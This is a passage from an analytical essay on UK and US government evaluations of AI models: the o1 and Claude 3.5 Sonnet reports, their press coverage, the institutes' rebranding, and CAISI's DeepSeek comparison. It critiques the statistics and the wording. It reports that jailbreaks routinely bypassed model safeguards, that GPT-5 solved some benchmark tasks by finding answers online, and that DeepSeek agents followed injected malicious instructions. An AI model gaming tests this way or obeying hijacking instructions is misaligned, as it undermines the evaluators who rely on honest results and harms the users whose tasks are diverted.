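The largest gap in the table is in software engineering, where o1 scored 50% and the new Sonnet 67%, but the verdict mentions only o1's 10-point lead on Cybench. UK AISI averaged seven task families to get the software engineering scores, apparently including Bugged Tools, since the published averages come out right if it is counted. Without Bugged Tools, o1 would have scored 54% and the new Sonnet 66%. The tool problems therefore explain some of the gap but probably not all of it, although they may have affected other families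 too. In the technical report, UK AISI said that, given the limitations, the results in this domain were "fairly strong".

A comparison with other models also doesn't show how capable any of them are. The biology findings on the November summary page included a comparison with human experts, but the December findings did not. According to the technical report, o1 seemed weaker than the experts on four of the five question sets and similar on the fifth, which is about reading tables. But when US AISI asked each question about planning DNA cloning 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the experts. This is a stricter measure than Pass@N because one lucky answer isn't enough. The set has only 33 questions, and US AISI skipped the 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences because of the cost. Even so, it seems more useful to know that o1 matched PhD-level experts on this set than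 that it was "generally comparable" to other models.

US AISI also found a reason to take the biology scores less seriously. When it rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to give their own answers instead of choosing from a list, most models did worse. Some of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, so the drop partly reflects strict grading. The technical report includes this experiment and states that US AISI remained "uncertain" how o1's biological capabilities might translate into real-world risks, but the page omits both.

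The page also omits UK AISI's observation that o1-preview could warn users when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise them on how to avoid it. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same. This was a guess based on tests of o1-preview, but a model on par with its predecessors may share their harmful abilities.

Readers could also easily apply the verdict to the wrong version of o1. *o1*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, ranks the released o1 first among the 86 models tracked at its release, with 141 points on a general index of capabilities. On the same index, o1-preview has 135 points and the new Sonnet has 133. A general index can't show how good the released model was at hacking, but these scores suggest that "on par" would have been a poor description of the model as a whole.

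### Four tasks on Cybench

The exception for cryptography comes from Cybench, where each model again had ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking tasks. o1 solved 18 tasks at least once. The best reference models, the new Sonnet and o1-preview, solved 14 each. The report gives these scores as percentages, 45.0 ± 8.0 and 35.0 ± 7.6. If the models had taken separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 percentage points. The gap is 10 points, so the averages alone don't establish a real difference between the models.

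o1 solved every task that any reference model solved, and three that none of them did. It solved all 14 tasks that the new Sonnet solved and four more: those three, and one that only one other reference model solved. Because both models took the same tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is just under five points, and o1's lead is about twice that.

This makes the lead look more certain than it is, because the calculation works best when the models differ on many tasks, and here they differ on only four. A sign test is more suitable. It ignores the 36 tasks on which the models had the same result. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning each of the other four tasks, so the chance of o1 winning all four would be (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. The two-sided test also counts the equally unlikely result of the new Sonnet winning all four, which doubles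 the probability to 1 in 8, or 0.125. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05, which would have required o1 to win six tasks out of six.

The three new tasks aren't equally strong evidence. o1 solved Permuted in all ten attempts, while each of the four reference models failed it ten times, which luck can't reasonably explain. o1 solved Partial Tenacity three times and noisy-crc once. If that one noisy-crc attempt had failed, o1 and the new Sonnet would have differed on three tasks, and the sign test would have given a p-value of 0.25. So o1 could clearly solve at least one task that the others couldn't, but it's much less clear that it would do better on a new set of hacking tasks.

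The evidence that cryptography was o1's particular strength is also weaker than the verdict suggests. All three tasks that o1 solved and no reference model had were in cryptography, but so were 12 of the 25 tasks that no reference model had solved. Three tasks picked at random from those 25 would all be cryptography about one time in ten. UK AISI also found no task in vulnerability discovery or exploitation that only o1 could solve.

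The tested version of o1 did worse than the new Sonnet in six of the seven software engineering task families, and the same sign test again gives a p-value of 0.125. By this measure, the evidence that it was worse at software engineering is as strong as the evidence that it was better on Cybench, but the verdict mentions only the Cybench result.

Cybench may have understated o1's ability. The other models had mostly stopped solving new tasks well before the limit of 100 messages, but o1 was still solving more, so a higher limit might have widened its lead. Like the reference models, though, o1 solved none of the 16 tasks that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes.

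### Two results for the apprentice tasks

The institutes published two different scores for o1 on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks. According to both the summary page and the results section of the technical report, o1 solved 36% and the best reference model, which the results section identifies as the new Sonnet, solved 46%. But the list of findings at the start of the report's cyber part gives 46% for both models.

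The 36% overall score for apprentice tasks can't be right. According to the results section, there were 13 apprentice tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36%. The closest possible score is 38%, for five tasks. A few lines later, 36% appears again as o1's score on apprentice tasks in vulnerability discovery alone, so someone may have copied that number into the wrong place. The overall score for technical non-expert tasks, 79%, also matches the score for vulnerability discovery, though that could be a coincidence.

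Both models probably solved six of the 13 tasks, as the list of findings implies, though o1 may have solved five and someone divided by 14, the number of tasks in November. These explanations differ by one task, and the standard error on a score of six out of 13 is about 14 percentage points, so the difference doesn't change any sensible conclusion about o1. It does affect what readers of the page believe, because the page presents a deficit that may not exist.

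NIST's website lists the summary page as updated on 4 February 2025, seven weeks after publication. The page doesn't describe what changed, and it still has 36%. The technical report still has both versions, and neither document has a correction notice.

### Reference scores that moved

The new Sonnet was the model under test in November and a reference model in December, so comparing the two reports shows how much the same model's score can change between evaluations. The old Sonnet was a reference model in both.

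| Test | Model | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Pass@10 | New Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cybench, Pass@10 | Old Sonnet | 35% | 32.5% |
| UK AISI cyber, apprentice level | New Sonnet | 36% of 14 tasks | 46% of 13 tasks |
| MLAgentBench | New Sonnet | 57% | 49% |
| MLAgentBench | Old Sonnet | 46% | 30% |

The two Sonnets swapped places on Cybench, which fits November's finding that the gap between them was smaller than measurement error. Scores on individual tasks changed more than the totals. No model had solved Delulu more than twice in ten attempts in November, but in December one reference model solved it nine times. US AISI had changed its agent to accommodate o1, and the changes may have helped other models too.

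On the apprentice tasks, the new Sonnet went from five out of 14 to six out of 13. UK AISI doesn't say which task it dropped or why. Results changed at other levels too. In the November report, US AISI and UK AISI named four tasks that the new Sonnet could solve and the old one couldn't. By December the old Sonnet had solved at least three of them. The model hadn't changed, so the difference must have come from the agent, the tasks or luck.

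The largest drop is on MLAgentBench, and the report doesn't explain it. The new Sonnet scored 57% in November, but the best reference score in December was 49%, with o1-preview and the new Sonnet almost exactly tied. The December text still refers to nine tasks, but the table lists eight, omitting one on predicting house prices. The missing task didn't cause the drop, since without it the new Sonnet's November score would have been slightly higher, at 58%.

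US AISI had also changed the rules. It gave each model ten attempts per task instead of five, and up to 100 messages per attempt instead of 60. But it also limited the total time an attempt could spend running tools to 120 minutes, when previously an attempt could last up to ten hours. The new Sonnet's score fell on seven of the eight remaining tasks. The time limit is probably the main reason, because training a machine-learning model takes time and the extra messages should have helped, if anything. US AISI would have had to test under both sets of rules to be sure.

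The summary pages include none of this and describe the test in almost the same words both times. Under the same rules, the new Sonnet and o1 were less than one point apart. o1 led by 81% to 73% when only each model's best attempt at each task counted, a measure US AISI considered closer to realistic use. But someone who compared NIST's November and December pages would find 57% for the new Sonnet and 48% for o1, and might conclude that o1 was clearly worse at AI development.

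## How the 2024 reports were quoted, and the new US mandate of 2025

Journalists and campaigners who wrote about the 2024 reports mostly ignored the scores and quoted a few phrases, nearly all from the summary page on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The o1 report came out a week before Christmas and seems to have drawn very little coverage, so its verdict, "on par with the reference models", wasn't widely repeated.

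### Phrases in circulation

The retelling began before there was a report to quote. In Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the launch post of 22 October, one sentence mentions the "joint pre-deployment testing" by the two institutes. The next sentence gives Anthropic's own finding that its ASL-2 standard "remains appropriate" for the model. (ASL-2 is one of the safety levels in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections a model needs as it becomes more capable.)

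Two weeks later, Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) merged the two sentences into a claim that Anthropic worked with the institutes on tests "to ensure" that the model met ASL-2. This wording makes it look as if two governments endorsed a company's safety rating, but the launch post credits the ASL-2 finding to Anthropic alone. AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in an academic database, lists the ASL-2 conclusion under the developer's own evaluations and the institutes' work under external red-teaming or auditing.

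The report was published on 19 November. MLex covered it the same day, and TIME covered it in an article on an international meeting that week. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, based an argument on it. The table compares the summary page's wording with theirs.

| Summary page | Later version | Caveats that survived |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: safeguards "can be routinely circumvented"; US AISI: circumvented "in most cases" | TIME: both institutes found they could be "routinely circumvented" | "Preliminary" and "consistent with prior research" |
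| "Separate but complementary tests" | MLex: the same words | The note that only the US biology results are public |
| With tools, biology scores "at times exceeding measured human expert baselines" | Center for AI Policy: able to "match and at times exceed" experts | The need for tools, but not the scores below experts "in most instances" |
| "Limited time period with finite resources" | Center for AI Policy: "To make matters worse", the institutes had limited time and resources | The whole caveat, as a reason for more worry |

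TIME's slip is small, because both institutes' best attacks did get past the safeguards most of the time. But a reader would think the institutes shared one finding, when they had run separate tests and graded them differently. MLex made a small change too, replacing "safeguard efficacy" with "safety capabilities", which sounds more like a verdict on safety than the institutes intended.

The caveats that remained when the reports were quoted are mostly a word or two long or right next to the finding. Both TIME and the Center for AI Policy kept "consistent with prior research", which directly follows each jailbreak result on the summary page. They both omitted the more important warning, in a paragraph above the findings, that the results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks".

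### Raimondo's remarks

On 20 November, the day after the Claude report came out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke in San Francisco at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, includes a strict rule: "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." Later in the speech, she cited the Claude report as the "first ever joint governmental pre-deployment test of an advanced AI model" but gave none of its results.

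But in that report the institutes had declined to judge whether the model was safe to release. Taken literally, Raimondo's rule would have kept the new Sonnet and every other model the institutes had tested off the market, because the institutes certified none of them. She probably meant it as a goal. Her next sentence is about the need to advance the science of testing, and she conceded that "we aren't where we need to be yet" and described US AISI as "not a regulator". Still, someone who heard about certification and then about a joint government test could easily assume that the test was a certification.

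She may not have spoken the line, since TIME's quotations from the speech differ from the prepared text in places. The rule TIME quotes, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people", is much weaker than the certification rule because it allows a release unless someone has shown the model to be dangerous, rather than requiring someone to show first that it is safe. The institutes had not claimed to show that models were safe or that they were dangerous.

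### The Center for AI Policy's argument

The Center for AI Policy found "alarming questions" in the Claude report. It was concerned that, with bioinformatic tools, the model could match or beat human experts at working with DNA and protein sequences, which could help someone engineer a harmful pathogen. Public jailbreaks also got past the safeguards in most cases. The Center called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination" and argued that any other industry would recall a product that failed key safety tests. It wanted more oversight of frontier models and said Congress should, at a minimum, formally authorize US AISI.

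The part about safeguards is well supported. The Center took its description of the jailbreaks almost word for word from NIST's page, and later evidence from Anthropic, the model's developer, also supports it. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaking prompts and tried them on the same October model. Without extra classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), 86% of the prompts succeeded.

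The biology part is accurate but selective. The Center was more precise than the summary page, specifying that the high scores were on DNA and protein sequences, but it left out NIST's finding that without tools the model was well below experts in most instances. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI single out three question sets as particularly relevant to biological risk, covering sequences, DNA cloning and laboratory protocols. The new Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences but significantly worse on the other two, and someone trying to make a pathogen would presumably need help with more than sequences.

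The Center also repeated the report's list of areas where AI is advancing quickly, such as protein design and automated laboratories. The list gives background on why the institutes test biology and includes no results about Claude. The article left out the report's next sentence, which was about the benefits for research, medicine and manufacturing.

A bigger problem is that nobody tested the "terrible combination". US AISI measured biological skill with ordinary research questions, which the model answers without any jailbreak. It measured safeguards with malicious requests, and wrote that this part assessed whether the model complied, not its overall capability. The two are still related, because the jailbreaks also worked on requests about chemical and biological weapons, and UK AISI's main jailbreak barely lowered the model's accuracy on harmless science questions. A jailbroken Claude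 could therefore plausibly give some real help with dangerous biology, but the Center's comparison with expert biologists who offer to design a virus for terrorists goes far beyond anything the institutes measured.

The recall analogy has a similar weakness. A product fails a safety test when it falls short of a standard, and the institutes hadn't set one. They wrote that the safeguards tests "cannot draw conclusions on the overall risks of the system". The Center could fairly reply that safeguards have failed if most attacks succeed, even without an official pass mark. But that reasoning applies to the whole industry, because the institutes described the result as consistent with what researchers had found in other systems. The Center might well accept that, since it suspected other companies of investing even less in safety.

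The Center's phrase "To make matters worse" is a mostly fair use of the caveat about limited time. The institutes expected real users to find ways to "more thoroughly bypass" the safeguards than their staff had. In jailbreak testing, limited time can only cause testers to miss weaknesses, so the measured success rate is more likely to be too low than too high. However, the Center left out the end of the sentence, where the institutes add that this "complicates interpretation" of their findings.

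Its recommendation of a permanent testing institute is easier to defend than its alarm about the first results. A legislator could want such an institute whether or not the results were alarming, and the tests had at least produced information about the safeguards that didn't come from the company selling the model.

### "Comparable to reference models"

A reader could draw the opposite conclusion from the same page, that the new Sonnet changes very little in biology because it was "comparable to reference models" already on the market. It's hard to find anyone who argued this outright. Campus Technology's sentence about ASL-2 comes closest, but it predates the report. Still, this is a natural way to read the page, and the institutes included the reference models partly to allow this kind of reasoning.

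The phrase covers only the test without tools, though. When US AISI gave the models tools for the sequence questions, the new Sonnet beat both the reference models and the human experts. The technical report includes both comparisons, but on the summary page NIST mentions only the one with the experts. So "comparable" is wrong for the biology result that alarmed the Center for AI Policy.

A more general problem with taking comfort from the comparison is that it measures how much a new model differs from recent ones, not how far models have already come. By December the new Sonnet was one of the reference models for o1. If every new model only has to resemble the last few, capabilities could rise a long way without any single report describing a jump. Taking comfort from the comparison also assumes that the existing models are acceptable, and the institutes hadn't concluded that about any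 of them.

On biology, the report gives fairly weak support to either reading, especially since US AISI left out weapons knowledge and UK AISI withheld its results. It does support the Center on safeguards.

### Whether the reports could inform a release

Both reports came out after the models they cover were on sale, so neither could have affected a release. The private findings could have, because both companies received them before release. In public, however, the companies attributed their release decisions to their own rules. Anthropic cited ASL-2, and OpenAI stated in the o1 system card that it could deploy only models with a "post-mitigation" score of medium or below on its own risk scorecard. The institutes had tested a version of o1 without its full mitigations, so their results would not have translated directly into a post-mitigation score. Neither Anthropic's launch post nor OpenAI's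 card indicates whether the governments' findings changed anything.

Researchers seem to have written little about these two reports. The business magazine Raconteur, writing about UK AISI's work more broadly, pointed out that the findings are nonbinding and that institutes in different countries use different methods. It said this has led some to argue that such tests can't be a basis for declaring a model safe or unsafe, which is close to the institutes' own disclaimer.

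But a test can inform a release decision without settling it. A developer that learns before launch that an old jailbreak still works can fix it or watch accounts more closely, and a large jump in hacking ability would be a good reason to delay the launch. The institutes described the safeguards tests as a way to help developers protect their systems, and they planned longer tests of models after release. They avoided any rule connecting a result to a consequence.

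Governments would need such a rule if testing became mandatory. At the San Francisco meeting, according to TIME, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei supported mandatory testing but added that "we also need to be really careful about how we do it". The next changes to the institutes did not move toward mandatory testing.

### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the British institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It adds that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) gave much the same reasons ten days later in a letter to the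 chair of the Commons science committee.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is slightly at odds with "renewed focus" in the same sentence. The 2024 reports mostly support his claim. Neither included tests for bias, and for the Claude report UK AISI had already used a private set of criminal requests that it developed in consultation with the Home Office. The February announcement made this cooperation more formal, with a joint team on criminal misuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security".

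Criticism extended beyond the joint reports. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described "safety" as a wider term than "security" because it also covers misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, objected to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw this as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier models. It considers such uses a security risk in themselves because the models are vulnerable to attack.

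The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Anthropic, whose models UK AISI tests, was therefore also becoming a partner in the government's growth plans, though nothing in the announcement gives the company influence over evaluations.

### US AISI becomes CAISI

The US mandate changed on 3 June 2025, when the Department of Commerce issued a statement with "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. In it, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" and that CAISI would make sure commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

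The complaint doesn't seem to apply to the 2024 reports. US AISI had no power to restrict a model, and had written that its tests weren't meant to decide which requests models should refuse. Lutnick may have been thinking of the previous administration's AI policy in general. Carvao (2025), a commentator at the Harvard Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory" because it promises both to hold companies to national security standards and to free them from such standards. NIST was more restrained in a June presentation, where the slide on the change describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact and leaves out the remark about censorship (NIST, 2025).

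Below Lutnick's words, the U.S. Department of Commerce listed CAISI's tasks. Some of them continue US AISI's work, such as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Others are quite different:

- assessing "the capabilities of U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international AI competition"
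- looking for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for someone to control or get into a system)
- guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards"

People who welcomed the change tended to stress the first group. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the change as the institute's "core mission under a new name" and as evidence of bipartisan support. MeriTalk reported that the rebrand would not mean abandoning safety concerns. In July, Carvao argued instead that the new name marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards "innovation, speed, and global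 competitiveness above all".

Both sides can find support in the list, but the new tasks probably affected the wording of later evaluations more than the name did. In 2024 the institutes compared models to judge what a new release added, and warned that the comparison couldn't reliably rank them. An agency that has to assess the state of competition between countries can't easily include that warning, because the job is mostly ranking. CAISI also now had a duty to promote one side of the comparison. That duty gives readers a reason to check which tests and reference models CAISI chose, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

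### What the AI Action Plan asked for

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which turned these tasks into more specific instructions. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, has the full wording. In a section on free speech and American values, the Plan tells CAISI to do research and, "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models. These evaluations are limited to the models' "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

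A later part, on national security, gives CAISI a much broader job. Working with national security agencies, it should evaluate "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and the rest of the economy. These evaluations should cover the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, a list worded almost the same as in the June statement. CAISI should also work with the developers of frontier models to test them for national security risks.

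Only the instruction on censorship mentions publishing, and the words "as appropriate" make even that optional. The Plan neither calls for nor forbids publishing CAISI's comparisons of capability and security. All of these instructions are "recommended policy actions", though an agency inside the executive branch would presumably treat a White House recommendation as more than advice.

Commentators also simplified this. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, wrote that the Plan directs NIST to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party "directives", but the Plan's term is "talking points". A model can repeat talking points because they were common in its training data, whereas following directives suggests that somebody gave an order. The law firm Steptoe quoted the clause in full, including "as appropriate". CSET also noted that the Plan tells NIST to remove references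 to misinformation from a risk framework that doesn't specifically mention it.

Several policy groups welcomed the Plan's emphasis on evaluation. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* approved of keeping the government at the forefront of testing frontier models for national risks. The Institute for Law & AI thought the science of evaluation was still at an early stage but found the Plan's proposals for CAISI to support it promising.

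There are reasons to doubt that these instructions suit a neutral evaluator. The Plan asks CAISI to assess the state of international competition, but it already states that America "currently leads on AI capabilities". That was probably true in July 2025, but an agency that found otherwise would have been contradicting the White House. The Plan also asks CAISI to test only Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. A separate item on federal contracts requires American models to be "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", but gives CAISI no part in checking them. To show that Chinese models are unusual, CAISI would have to test American models on the same questions, as the institutes did with their reference models in 2024.

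The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the Plan and found public evidence that agencies had made progress on most of them, with model evaluations among the results. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as a product of the Plan, and lists performance, cost, security and adoption as the areas where CAISI found the Chinese models behind. The Plan had explicitly called for evaluation of each of these areas except cost.

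## September 2025: how the DeepSeek evaluation stated its comparisons

CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025: R1, R1-0528 (an updated version of R1), and V3.1. DeepSeek had already released all three as open-weight models, so this was not a pre-deployment test. Axios called the evaluation the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek against leading American models. The technical report is 69 pages long, according to *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek* (Mireles, 2025), a blog post from the following week that also reproduced the press release. NIST updated the press release in November, but the wording of the findings still matches that copy.

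For comparison, CAISI tested four American models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 are large closed models, whose weights the companies don't release. GPT-5-mini is a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5, and gpt-oss is an open-weight model from OpenAI. All four come from the two companies that had signed testing agreements in 2024, so "U.S. models" in the press release covers only their models. MeriTalk pointed out that xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language, wasn't tested.

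NIST counts 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. CAISI built the private ones with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Thirteen of the 19 measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and political narratives.

CAISI had the same DeepSeek weights as everyone else, so it avoided the trouble with an early version that had hampered the o1 report. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the weights of all seven models locally instead of using the vendors' services, but this can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss. CAISI must have used a hosted service for the closed models, which could affect its cost and safeguard results.

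According to the first sentence of the press release, DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones "in performance, cost, security and adoption". The models being compared change from finding to finding, though the sentence reads like a single comparison.

| Finding in the press release | DeepSeek side | American side |
|---|---|---|
| "Over 20% more tasks" solved | V3.1 | The best model |
| Costs "35% less" | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini |
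| "12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions | R1-0528 | "Frontier" models |
| 94% of malicious requests answered, against 8% | R1-0528 | Reference models |
| "Four times as many" misleading narratives | DeepSeek models | Reference models |
| Downloads up "nearly 1,000%" | DeepSeek models | None |

### "Over 20% more tasks"

According to the press release, the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1 in software engineering and cyber. If V3.1 solved 50 tasks out of 100, the American model could have solved more than 70 (20 percentage points more) or more than 60 (a fifth more). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 page about a different Chinese model, contains the scores that show which meaning is correct. It lists results on eight tests for DeepSeek's models and three of the American ones, but not for GPT-5-mini.

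| Test | V3.1 | Best American model | Gap in points | Extra tasks solved | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) | 33.5 | 84% | 49.5% |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 36.7% | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 30.0 | 82% | 42.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54.8% | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 11.9 | 22% | 42.6% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.6% | 91.9% (GPT-5) | 14.3 | 18% | 72.9% |
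| GPQA (science) | 79.3% | 86.9% (GPT-5) | 7.6 | 10% | 71.2% |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 82.2% | 87.7% (GPT-5) | 5.5 | 7% | 77.7% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.2% | 91.8% (GPT-5) | 5.6 | 6% | 82.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.0% | 90.2% (Opus 4) | 1.2 | 1% | 85.5% |

On SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes real past bugs in open-source software, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 12 points, which is 22% more tasks. So "over 20%" is a ratio, and it describes the smallest of the three gaps in software and cyber. On both cyber tests, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives the range, "between 20% and 80% more", which is more informative than the press release. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* gives only the upper end, "up to 80%".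 MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek's model falls behind by 20%, which is about right for software but far too small for Cybench, where V3.1 solved 46% fewer tasks than GPT-5.

NIST also wrote that the gap is "largest for software engineering and cyber tasks", but whether that is true depends on the measure. It is true of these eight tests by the ratio of tasks solved. In percentage points, V3.1 was further behind on OTIS-AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, than on SWE-bench Verified. By the ratio of tasks failed, the gap is widest in mathematics, since V3.1 failed 2.8 times as many OTIS-AIME problems as GPT-5 and 2.3 times as many Cybench tasks. The ratio of tasks solved is always small when the weaker model already solves most of a test. On MMLU-Pro, for example, a perfect score would mean only 12% more correct answers than V3.1 gave.

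The models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro. All three DeepSeek models scored between 87% and 89%, and Opus 4 scored 90%. Under the phrase "across almost every benchmark", this 1.2-point gap counts as an American win in the same way as the 33.5-point gap on Cybench. The press release does not mention that the knowledge test scores were close, but iHLS reported similar results on science and general knowledge and a slight American lead in mathematics.

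### Which American model was best

The best scores in the table come from two models, GPT-5 and Opus 4, although the phrase "the best U.S. model" suggests only one. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight tests, so a version of the claim would hold for GPT-5 alone. But on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 solved only 15% more tasks than V3.1, and the "over 20%" figure is correct only because Opus 4 did better. Opus 4 lost to V3.1 on three tests, one in science and two in mathematics.

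V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests and lost only the two in cyber. This is the most relevant comparison for developers who want to download and run a model, since GPT-5 and Opus 4 aren't available that way. The heading of the performance finding is accurate because it is limited to "the best U.S. reference models". The opening sentence uses only the phrase "U.S. models", even though gpt-oss scored below V3.1 on most of the tests. MeriTalk made the broader claim explicit by reporting that three DeepSeek models fell behind four American ones "across almost every benchmark", which the table contradicts.

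Comparing each country's best model is reasonable if the question is which country has the most capable one, and answering that was part of CAISI's new mandate. But it makes the result depend heavily on one or two models. On Cybench, GPT-5 was 27 points ahead of Opus 4, while Opus 4 was only seven points ahead of V3.1. Most of the American lead on that test came from GPT-5, which also led the other American models in the table.

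GPT-5's lead of 33.5 points over V3.1 on Cybench is too large to be an accident of which tasks are in the benchmark. With 40 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 10 points even when the two models' results are treated as coming from separate sets of tasks, so the lead is more than three standard errors. (A score of 73.5% isn't a whole number of tasks out of 40, so the scores must be averages over several attempts, not Pass@10 scores like those on the 2024 summary pages.) By the same calculation, gpt-oss's lead of 9.5 points over V3.1 is less than one standard error.

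Cheating doesn't explain GPT-5's lead on Cybench either. In a separate analysis of what agents did during its tests, NIST identified three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the solution online, and none for Opus 4, R1 or R1-0528. Even if all three had happened in a single run through the 40 tasks, excluding them would lower GPT-5's score by only 7.5 percentage points.

### The software score and the agent

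The software result has a more serious problem. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, a newsletter on open models, compared CAISI's results with DeepSeek's own published scores. The scores were close on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and a third knowledge test, which suggests that CAISI ran the models correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's scores were "off by a wide margin". Lambert and Brand blamed a weak harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and concluded that CAISI had understated DeepSeek's performance on one of the most closely watched benchmarks.

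A weak harness would probably have lowered the American scores as well. In its 2026 evaluation of a later DeepSeek model, V4, NIST acknowledged that CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The gap is therefore more trustworthy than the scores, but only if the harness lowered every model's score by about the same amount. The 2024 evaluators had warned that an agent can suit one model better than another. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI attributed the differences between its scores and the developers' own to agent setups, token budgets, available tools, randomness and dataset variations. The 12-point gap is small enough for some of these factors to matter.

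The word "lags" also leaves out how quickly DeepSeek was improving. R1, which DeepSeek launched in January 2025, solved 25% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 17% of the Cybench tasks. V3.1 solved 55% and 40%. CAISI tested both models in the same evaluation, but the press release doesn't mention the improvement.

### "35% less"

NIST wrote that "one U.S. reference model" cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks. The press release doesn't name the model, but Axios identified it as GPT-5-mini. Ticong explains that DeepSeek had lower list prices, but GPT-5-mini was cheaper once CAISI counted retries, tool calls and everything else needed to complete a task.

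Measuring the cost of finished work is better than comparing price lists. If model A costs half as much per word as model B but needs three times as many words, the same work costs more with A. It also makes sense to compare V3.1 with an American model that performs about as well, because a price comparison between a strong model and a weak one wouldn't be very useful. According to Daily Security Review, the technical report explains this pairing and acknowledges its limits.

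The large performance gaps in cyber and software come from GPT-5 and Opus 4, not GPT-5-mini, and the press release has no cost figures for those two models. Someone who reads that DeepSeek lags in "performance" and "cost" will probably imagine an American model that is both far better and cheaper, but no finding in the press release describes one. An average over 13 benchmarks can also hide tests on which V3.1 was cheaper. The cost of using an open-weight model also depends on who hosts it, and a customer can change hosts.

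The heading above the finding is broader than the finding, saying that "DeepSeek models" cost more than "comparable U.S. models". Later accounts were broader still. CADE reported that "US models" did similar tasks for about a third less, and Axios wrote that DeepSeek trailed "far behind American competitors on performance and cost". MeriTalk reversed the comparison and wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. If GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents for work that costs a dollar with V3.1, V3.1 costs 1/0.65 times as much, or 54% more, so MeriTalk's mistake understated DeepSeek's extra cost.

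The finding also dated quickly. In 2026, NIST reported that V4 was cheaper than its American comparison model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Hijacked agents

CAISI used V3.1 to test performance but R1-0528 to test security, because it considered R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model. Both choices favored DeepSeek, but a customer who chooses V3.1 for its software skills also gets its weaker resistance to attack.

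Agents based on R1-0528 were "on average, 12 times more likely" than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The press release omits the two rates behind this ratio. They could be 12% and 1%, or 96% and 8%, and the difference would matter to a company deciding whether to use the model. Since R1-0528's rate can't exceed 100%, the American average can't have been above about 8%.

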